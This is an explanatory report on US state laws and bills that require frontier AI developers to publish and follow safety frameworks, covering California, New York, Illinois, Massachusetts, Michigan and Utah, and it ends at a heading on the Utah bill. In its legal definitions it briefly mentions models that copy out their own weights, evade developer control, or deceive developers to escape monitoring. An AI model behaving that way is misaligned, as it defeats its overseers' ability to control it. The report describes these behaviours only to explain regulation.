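# Proposals to require AI safety frameworks by law outside California, New York and the EU

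## What is a safety framework, and where is one already required by law?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits the catastrophic risks of its most capable models. These models, usually called frontier models, are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current ability, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since required versions of them by law. The document has various names in statutes and bills, including "frontier AI framework" and "safety and security protocol".

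A framework normally covers risk thresholds, capability tests, safeguards, the security of the model and rules for revising the document. A threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra protection. For biological weapons, a developer might set it at expert-level help in making a pathogen. The developer then tests how close each new model comes to that level. If a model reaches it, the developer applies the safeguards it has named in advance, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. The developer also guards the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, because a thief who copies the weights has the model. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises for laboratory staff the minimum security that the EU's Code of Practice sets. Companies that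 sign the code must defend at least against insiders and against outside attackers who do not work for a state. Under the code, insiders include a model that copies out its own weights. The rules for revision state when the developer will reopen the document and how it will announce changes.

Anthropic faced such a decision in April 2026 with its Mythos model, which could find large numbers of software vulnerabilities. The company gave the model to a limited set of vetted organisations instead of releasing it to the public. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats the case as evidence both for and against voluntary restraint. Anthropic kept its promise, but no authority could have compelled it to, and another company might have released the model.

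Safety frameworks address a narrower set of risks than AI harm in general. California's statute, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Discrimination, loss of privacy and lost jobs fall outside the definition, though other laws may cover them.

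### From promise to statute

The promise that Anthropic kept dates from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to commitments arranged by the British and South Korean governments. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. A company that broke these commitments faced no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, welcomed them in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany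 them.

California made the first attempt in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that went well beyond the Seoul text. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training began, build in the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill selected models by their size and cost, and in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote in the message that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

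The size test he objected to measures training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), combined with a training cost above $100 million. The bill also regulated computing clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running continuously at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The legal thresholds for models refer to total operations, abbreviated FLOP, but engineers also use that abbreviation for a machine's speed, and even CSIS defines it as operations per second.

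Newsom commissioned an expert report after the veto, and it recommended transparency as the place to start. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he had rejected the first. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). It requires a large developer to publish a framework and keep to it, and it drops the shutdown capability, the compulsory audit and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It does not drop the size test. SB 53 keeps the figure of 10^26 and reserves the framework duty for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the final law leans on size at least as heavily as the one Newsom vetoed. The change that made it acceptable seems to have been the lighter load of duties. (A state department must, however, recommend each year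 whether to update the definitions.)

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Its framework clause, as amended and printed in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), repeats California's almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. On 17 November 2026, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a third such law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists only those three states.

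The EU's approach is less direct. The EU AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but it leaves most of the detail, including the framework, to the Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the act. According to Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, signatories had to follow the code from August 2025, and the European Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026.

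Congress can override the American state laws, but not the European one, through what is called preemption. A state law has no force to the extent that a valid federal law preempts it, even if the federal law requires less of companies. SB 53 includes a clause under which it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The act also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of compliance with its own. SB 53 itself preempts city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers if they were adopted in 2025 or later.

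### Write, publish, follow, be checked

A law that requires a safety framework can oblige a developer to write one, publish it, follow it, or let someone outside the company check that it does. Most disputes over the bills concern the last two requirements.

| Text | Write | Publish | Follow | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Promised | Promised | Promised | None required; companies explain what part outsiders play, if any |
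| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Yes | Yearly audit |
| SB 53, California | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Yes | None required; developer describes its use of third parties |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, with redactions | Yes | None required; developer describes its use of third parties |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, a summary may do | Yes, for signatories | Outside evaluators test new models, with exceptions |

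The requirement to write and publish a framework changed little for companies that already did both. The California Legislature found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. SB 53 therefore lists ten subjects that every framework must address. They include the five parts described above and some that a company might prefer to leave out, such as how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally and how it makes sure its staff carry out the framework. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it has removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

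The law adds most by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks, which is called the adherence duty. A company that breaks a published promise in California now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. A materially false statement about compliance carries the same penalty, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act forbids the release of a dangerous model, but in a case like Mythos, a developer whose framework rules out release above a certain threshold would break the law by releasing the model anyway.

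The value of requiring companies to follow their own frameworks depends on what those frameworks say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders often could not determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Such vagueness makes the duty hard to enforce, since a prosecutor can hardly prove the breach of a promise that has no definite content. SB 1047 had addressed this problem by requiring developers to state their rules objectively, and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. SB 53 has no such clause and requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject. New York's wording, "describes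 in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, is a little stricter, though no court has yet ruled on how much. California may still interpret its law more strictly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail among the choices the state makes in implementing the law.

Both state laws also allow a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Neither law prohibits weakening the framework. Having to do so publicly may deter some changes, but not all.

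An outside check could address either difficulty by judging whether the company followed its framework or whether the framework was good enough. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, confirmed in mid-November that California law does not require laboratories to undergo an audit, although a newer statute sets up a voluntary scheme. The state relies instead on company reports, whistleblower protections and the attorney general. Of the three state laws, only the one in Illinois requires an outside audit.

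### Nine texts compared

CSIS compared nine texts to see how far such rules agree. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, and pending bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic had proposed. CSIS found broad agreement on how to govern a model. All nine have the developer adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. Nearly all add security measures, and most protect whistleblowers.

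The texts differ on which companies and models they govern and which risks they cover. SB 1047 covered companies that rent out computing power as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. The EU's heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and the EU can also designate a smaller model if it looks dangerous enough. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. Those counts rest on estimates, so the true numbers may well be higher. The European code also covers large-scale manipulation, which no American text in the comparison does, and its incident reports extend to rights violations and environmental damage.

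The nine texts do agree, but they are not nine independent judgments. Two are undertakings or proposals from the industry itself. CSIS observes that state drafters learned from one another and dropped the same controversial provisions; New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards SB 53 once California had settled on the final version. The same few companies, academics and campaign groups took part nearly everywhere. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. CSIS describes the shared measures as the minimum that all the parties could accept. The dropped provisions, including shutdown powers and bans on releasing high-risk models, would have constrained a developer whatever its own framework said.

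## How did Illinois become the third US state to require one?

Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, had introduced a framework bill in Illinois by February 2025, less than five months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required a developer to publish and follow a safety protocol, publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days, and hire an outside auditor once a year to judge whether it had followed the protocol.

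Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, filed two more bills on 3 February 2026. The broader one, summarised in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), required both large chatbot companies and frontier developers to have a "public safety and child protection plan". It also provided for outside audits. Didech introduced a House version, HB 4705. The findings printed with SB 3261 repeated California's complaint that voluntary reporting was uneven.

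Edly-Allen's other bill, *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), stayed closer to the California model. It applied only to frontier developers and would have required a framework on catastrophic risk, sent incident reports to the state's emergency management agency, and created a consortium to develop a public cloud computing service.

The law that passed has the same title, agency and framework duty as SB 3312, and the yearly audit found in HB 3506 and SB 3261. It leaves out chatbots and the computing service. The law's number, SB 315, originally belonged to a January 2025 bill that would have amended a different act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). On 11 May 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the bill's whole text, so the proposal did not have to start over as a new bill.

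The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 in the last week of the month. All five senators who voted against it were Republicans, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in Chicago on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

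### The rival bill: publish and be shielded

Another Senate bill, SB 3444, would have used safety frameworks for a different purpose. Senator Bill Cunningham, who chaired the subcommittee on AI and social media, filed it on 4 February 2026. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described the bill as an initiative of OpenAI.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have freed a developer from liability for "critical harms". It defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The harm had to come through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the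 developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a transparency report with the model.

Unlike the California law, SB 3444 would not have required developers to publish a framework. A developer that published nothing would only have gone without the shield. The conditions for the shield were also fairly easy to meet. A developer could skip both documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a comparable protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code requirements or by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

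In return, SB 3444 would have given the developer more protection from lawsuits. A person who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant was careless, but under the bill carelessness would not have been enough. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that for highly dangerous activities the law typically does not consider the defendant's state of mind at all. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261 instead. Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape SB 315, said that 90 per cent of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a WIRED report quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The group was campaigning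 on the issue, and the poll question, as the group described it, did not mention the bill's conditions, so the figure probably overstates informed opposition to SB 3444.

OpenAI's position changed during the spring. In April a spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, later called its blanket support an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, in which the shield is the central provision and the publishing rules mostly set the conditions for getting it.

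The Senate never voted on SB 3444. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no committee vote either, only repeated deadline extensions. When the last deadline arrived on 22 May, the day after SB 315 passed, the bill went back to the Assignments committee.

### What the act requires

The duties of SB 315 appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A large developer, on the same compute and revenue tests as in California, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The document has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

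- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing against them
- applying safeguards on the basis of those tests
- reviewing tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- revising the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
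- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

Illinois also kept California's looser wording, "approaches", instead of New York's. A developer must review the framework every year and may change it, even to weaken it, on the same terms as in California and New York.

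Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, stating basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, including the use of models that may never be released.

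The act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Some accounts of the act give the first deadline as 15 days. That figure may come from SB 3261, which, as Cutinello reported, would have given frontier developers that long.

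The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Members of the public may also report incidents. Reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the public will see only anonymised totals.

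The act's whistleblower provisions go further than California's, and New York's act has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer may not retaliate against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation or a catastrophic danger, or use a contract to stop them from reporting. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. The legislature also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect from retaliation any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

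The Illinois General Assembly capped the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with the amount depending on severity. The penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own framework, misses an audit, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement or omits a required document. Only the attorney general can seek it, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the framework duty covers, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of that revenue. The share is far smaller for the leading laboratories, so the publicity of a state lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

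Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement resembles a licence, but a company meets it by filing paperwork and paying, regardless of how good its safeguards are. The agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file.

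The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only its framework and audit requirements start later, on 1 January 2028. WTTW News incorrectly gave the later date for the whole law.

| Duty | Who | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fees | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | 1 January 2027 |
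| Incident reports | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers; anonymous channel at large ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a framework | Large developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | Large developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |

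Because of this split, during 2027 a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it has made under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have a framework. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires one and New York will from January 2027.

### Why it passed

Most of the text of SB 315 was already law in California and New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms in the three states. A company that complied with California's SB 53 could accept most of SB 315 at little extra cost, and legislators could point out that the industry was already subject to similar rules.

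OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, also supported the bill and testified in favour of it. Anthropic, which says it was the first laboratory to back the bill, sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI later wrote in the Daily Herald that it had appreciated the chance to engage with policymakers "as the bill took shape", and it praised the audits in particular. The companies' support made it hard for legislators to regard the bill as an attack on the industry, which may help to explain the lopsided votes.

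OpenAI would have preferred a federal law, but it had a strategic reason to support the Illinois one. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told senators in April that Illinois, California and New York could together "help create a de facto national direction of travel". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called this "reverse federalism", in which states agree on a set of safeguards while the federal government works towards a national standard. Legislators reasoned similarly, estimating that the three states have about 20 per cent of the US population but about 40 per cent of its AI market.

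The argument holds for frameworks, though market share is only part of the reason. A framework is a public document about a company's models, so a developer that writes one for California has in effect written it for everybody. A third state with the same rule therefore adds little to what the public learns. Illinois mainly added another attorney general who can enforce the promises, and an audit that residents of California and New York will also be able to read about.

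The sponsors presented state law as a fallback. "The states shouldn't be doing this," Didech said, in remarks quoted by the law firm Akerman. He said a federal approach would be best but Congress had not taken up the issue. The sponsors also argued that the danger was already visible. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, testified that three leading companies had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Legislators pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Didech also cited an attack on a water utility and a mass shooting that he described as inspired by AI. As he described them, neither attack necessarily meets the act's threshold for a catastrophe, which is the same as California's, so they are better evidence for concern about AI than for this particular law.

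### Objections and amendments

Most of the opposition concerned the audit, the one large departure from the other two laws. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the first draft to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as the auditor. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, complained to the committee about the cost and about the departure from the other laws, because he thought the three states were supposed to follow the same framework in this first year. His complaint shows a weakness of reverse federalism, which is that any improvement looks like a breach when the standard depends on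 states copying one another.

Edly-Allen replied that the audits were meant to make sure companies complied, and she amended the bill. The changes to the 11 May version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), drew on requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, Secure AI and the emergency management agency. The final text sets qualifications for auditors, protects confidential material and moves the first audits from 2027 to 2028. The May version let an equivalent federal rule replace only the section on incident reporting. The act lets such a rule replace all the state duties, but only if it also requires audits at least as strict as those of Illinois.

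The cost objection is weaker than it sounds for the startups Kudon represented, because the audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He answered that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in such a fast-growing industry, and that smaller companies adapting powerful open models could count as frontier developers. The first point may become true with time. In the second case, the smaller companies would have to produce transparency and incident reports, but they would not need a framework or an audit, and the act's main penalties apply only to large developers.

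Other critics wanted the law to require more. Wisor, who had campaigned for the bill, pointed out at the signing that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something dangerous. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the requirements modest and feared that they might become the long-term norm. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* urged other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework. These criticisms seem better founded than the complaints about cost, because SB 315 strengthens the check on whether companies keep their promises but lets them decide almost entirely what to promise.

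The emergency management agency implements much of the act, in consultation with the attorney general. It must provide a channel for incident reports and a confidential one for summaries of internal use, prescribe the disclosure form, calculate each company's fee and publish a list of the developers that have filed. It must also submit its first annual report to the governor and the legislature by 1 January 2029, with anonymised information on incidents and any recommended changes to the act. NYU Stern suggested that the agency also issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

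## What happened to the bills in other US states?

No state outside California, New York and Illinois has enacted a law requiring AI safety frameworks, although legislators in at least six others introduced bills to do so in 2025 or 2026. By December 2026 only the Massachusetts bill still had a realistic chance of passing, and it will expire on 5 January 2027 unless both chambers pass the same text.

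Framework bills are a very small part of state legislation on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI and placed 2.9 per cent of them, about six, in its category for frontier and foundation models. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. In 2026, lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills of all kinds, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, a review by the startup advocacy group Engine.

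| Bill and lead sponsor | Main duty | Furthest stage | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S 2630, Barry Finegold (D) | Framework, in California's words | Pending in March 2026 | Overtaken by the Senate text below |
| Massachusetts H 5576, Senate text, Finegold (D) | Framework, yearly audit, outside evaluation at least every 120 days | Passed the Senate, 24 July 2026 | In negotiation with the House |
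| Michigan HB 4668, Sarah Lightner (R) | Safety protocol, risk report every 90 days, yearly audit | House committee | Not enacted; lapses when the term ends |
| Utah HB 286, Doug Fiefia (R) | Public safety plan and child protection plan | House floor | Died without a final vote |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Catastrophic risk rules and child protection plan | Pending in March 2026 | Not enacted |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Catastrophic risk rules and child protection plan | Pending in March 2026 | Not enacted |
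| Minnesota HF 4532 / SF 4509 | Safety protocol, ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | House committee | Not enacted |

IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), a chart by an association of privacy professionals, lists bills covering foundation or frontier models in three other states: Connecticut, Vermont and Virginia. None of them seems to belong in the table. Connecticut adopted its bill, SB 5, which Engine describes as regulating frontier developers, but Engine calls Illinois the third state with a frontier safety law, after California and New York. Vermont's H.341 combines rules for foundation models with rules for automated decisions. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, an article by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, omits Vermont and Virginia from its list of states with bills on catastrophic risks from foundation models.

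The Virginia entry, for HB 713 and SB 365, is doubtful for other reasons too. The tracker marks only one kind of duty for it, but at least three for each framework bill, and the entry links to HB 2094, which is from the 2025 session. Virginia enacted a different bill, HB 797, in 2026, but according to Engine it only orders a study. Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* reported that Virginia Democrats tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills that year, partly because they feared losing federal broadband money.

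### Michigan and the older design

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced HB 4668 in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan consider the bill similar to the original version of New York's RAISE Act. It also resembles HB 3506, the first of the Illinois bills, which called for the same 90-day reports and yearly audit.

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would require a large developer, which it defines by spending on computing, to publish and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol has to cover twelve subjects, and on some of them the developer must commit itself more firmly than in California. It must state the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, with any justification for them, and what it will do if a model passes one. It must also identify the parts that give enough scientific detail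 for independent experts to assess its methods. The risks in question are those of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. (The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, misprints the sum as $1 million.)

The developer would publish a transparency report at least every 90 days, covering a period that ended 30 days earlier. For each type of critical risk, it would have to assess whichever of its models would be the most dangerous without safeguards, "whether deployed or not", unless it was the same model as in the last report. A company in Anthropic's position with Mythos would therefore have had to report on the model even if it had given nobody access. The developer would also keep its test results for five years, in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat the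 tests.

The bill's rules on reporting incidents, however, are looser than those in any of the three state laws. The protocol must describe under what conditions the developer will report an incident and to whom, but the bill sets no deadline and names no recipient. The duty to follow the protocol would therefore hold a company to a promise to report stolen model weights within a day, but would barely constrain a company that promised to report "where appropriate".

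The attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's activities presented an imminent critical risk, the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to stop or change them. The bill does not make an injunction depend on a breach of the protocol, so a court could in principle act against a developer that had faithfully followed a weak one. The duty to follow the protocol would not allow this on its own.

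Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that HB 4668 had support from both parties within weeks of its introduction. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project testified for it and a companion bill, HB 4667, which would add criminal penalties. He told legislators that AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control", according to MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI As Its Creators Struggle To Control*. But LegiList's *HB 4668* still showed the bill in a House committee in March 2026, although its duties would have begun on 1 January 2026. A few months later, CSIS judged that it was not close to final approval.

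Minnesota's HF 4532 went further than Michigan's bill. According to the automated summary in track.mn's *HF4532*, it would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. The summary defines a developer as anyone who has trained at least one AI model, with no size threshold, and critical harm as around 25 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 million in damage. If the summary is right, the bill would have covered many developers besides the leading laboratories, and harms far smaller than a catastrophe. The only action track.mn records is the bill's referral to the House commerce committee on 23 March 2026.

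### Massachusetts: a California copy becomes stricter

In Massachusetts, Senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat, first proposed *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, which would have created a trust fund for AI innovation alongside guardrails for frontier models. Its successor, *Senate No. 2630*, contained a Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which had the same title as California's law. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that it also reproduced that law's text. Like California's law, it did not require outside assessments.

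The Senate then passed a stricter version shortly after midnight on 24 July 2026 as part of a $575.4 million borrowing package for economic development, as the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported. According to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the additions would require a large developer to publish its catastrophic risk assessments and update them every 180 days, hire an auditor once a year to check compliance, and have a third party evaluate its models. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* would require these evaluations within 30 days of each risk report and at least every 120 days. No other state requires third-party evaluations of this kind.

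The evaluations divided the two companies that had jointly backed the Illinois law. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI wanted states to copy Illinois instead. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, said that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." The company also argued that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators feared. The requirement would not necessarily delay releases, because the evaluations would follow a fixed calendar and, Ryan reports, the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. A developer might still postpone a launch to avoid an embarrassing report soon afterwards.

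Two weeks earlier, the House had approved its own version of the package by 148 votes to 2, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). That version contains no frontier AI rules, although Representative Mark Cusack had proposed adding them in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*. Steptoe's tracker shows passage by both chambers, which is true of the economic development bill but not of its AI provisions. Governor Maura Healey's original proposal did not include them either.

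On 30 July the two chambers appointed a conference committee of three senators and three representatives to negotiate a single text. Its members include Senator Finegold and the leaders of the two budget committees, Aaron Michlewitz for the House and Michael Rodrigues for the Senate. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the package was still in committee on 3 December. Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*, reports that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, had already said he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then in negotiation. In early December, Michlewitz said that some bills might not pass, while Rodrigues was optimistic.

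Attaching the AI rules to a spending package made a vote on them more likely, since many legislators want the package for other reasons. It also tied the rules to unrelated disputes, including one over changing a voter-approved tax rebate law. The House could remove the AI rules and pass the rest, or the whole package could fail over taxes.

### Two plans in one bill

Three Republican-led states, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, considered bills that cover both catastrophic risk and child safety. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan group these bills with Illinois's SB 3261 because all four require a protection plan specifically for children. IAPP's tracker also gives all four the same scope code, which covers both foundation models and generative AI. The bills are too similar for this to be a coincidence, but Democrats sponsored the Illinois bill, so the approach is not exclusive to Republicans.

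The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which Representative Doug Fiefia proposed on 28 January 2026, would have required large developers to write, publish and follow a public safety plan. The bill defines a large developer by the same compute and revenue tests as California. The plan's ten subjects match those in the California and Illinois laws almost item by item, but the bill uses New York's stricter wording instead of California's.

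A large developer would also have needed a child protection plan with the same structure if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. This half of the bill covered the risk that the chatbot would treat a child in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, death or severe emotional distress if a human did the same. Injury included self-harm by the child. Before releasing a new model in such a chatbot, the developer would have had to publish a summary of its child safety assessments, as it would for catastrophic risks before releasing a frontier model.

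The Utah bill shared a common design with Illinois's SB 3261, but it covered only frontier developers and required them only to describe how they used third parties. SB 3261 also covered other large chatbot companies and required outside audits. A company could therefore have complied in Utah without complying in Illinois.

The child protection plan let sponsors point to a harm that voters already recognised. Fiefia told the Utah House about a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He accused its developer of rushing the release and not following its own safety protocols, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). His account supports requiring developers to follow their own protocols as much as it supports a child safety law. Chatbot bills were also doing well elsewhere. Engine counted close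 to 100 of them in 34 states in 2026, of which at least a dozen became law. None of the four bills that combined chatbot provisions with catastrophic risk provisions became law.

### How the White House stopped the Utah bill

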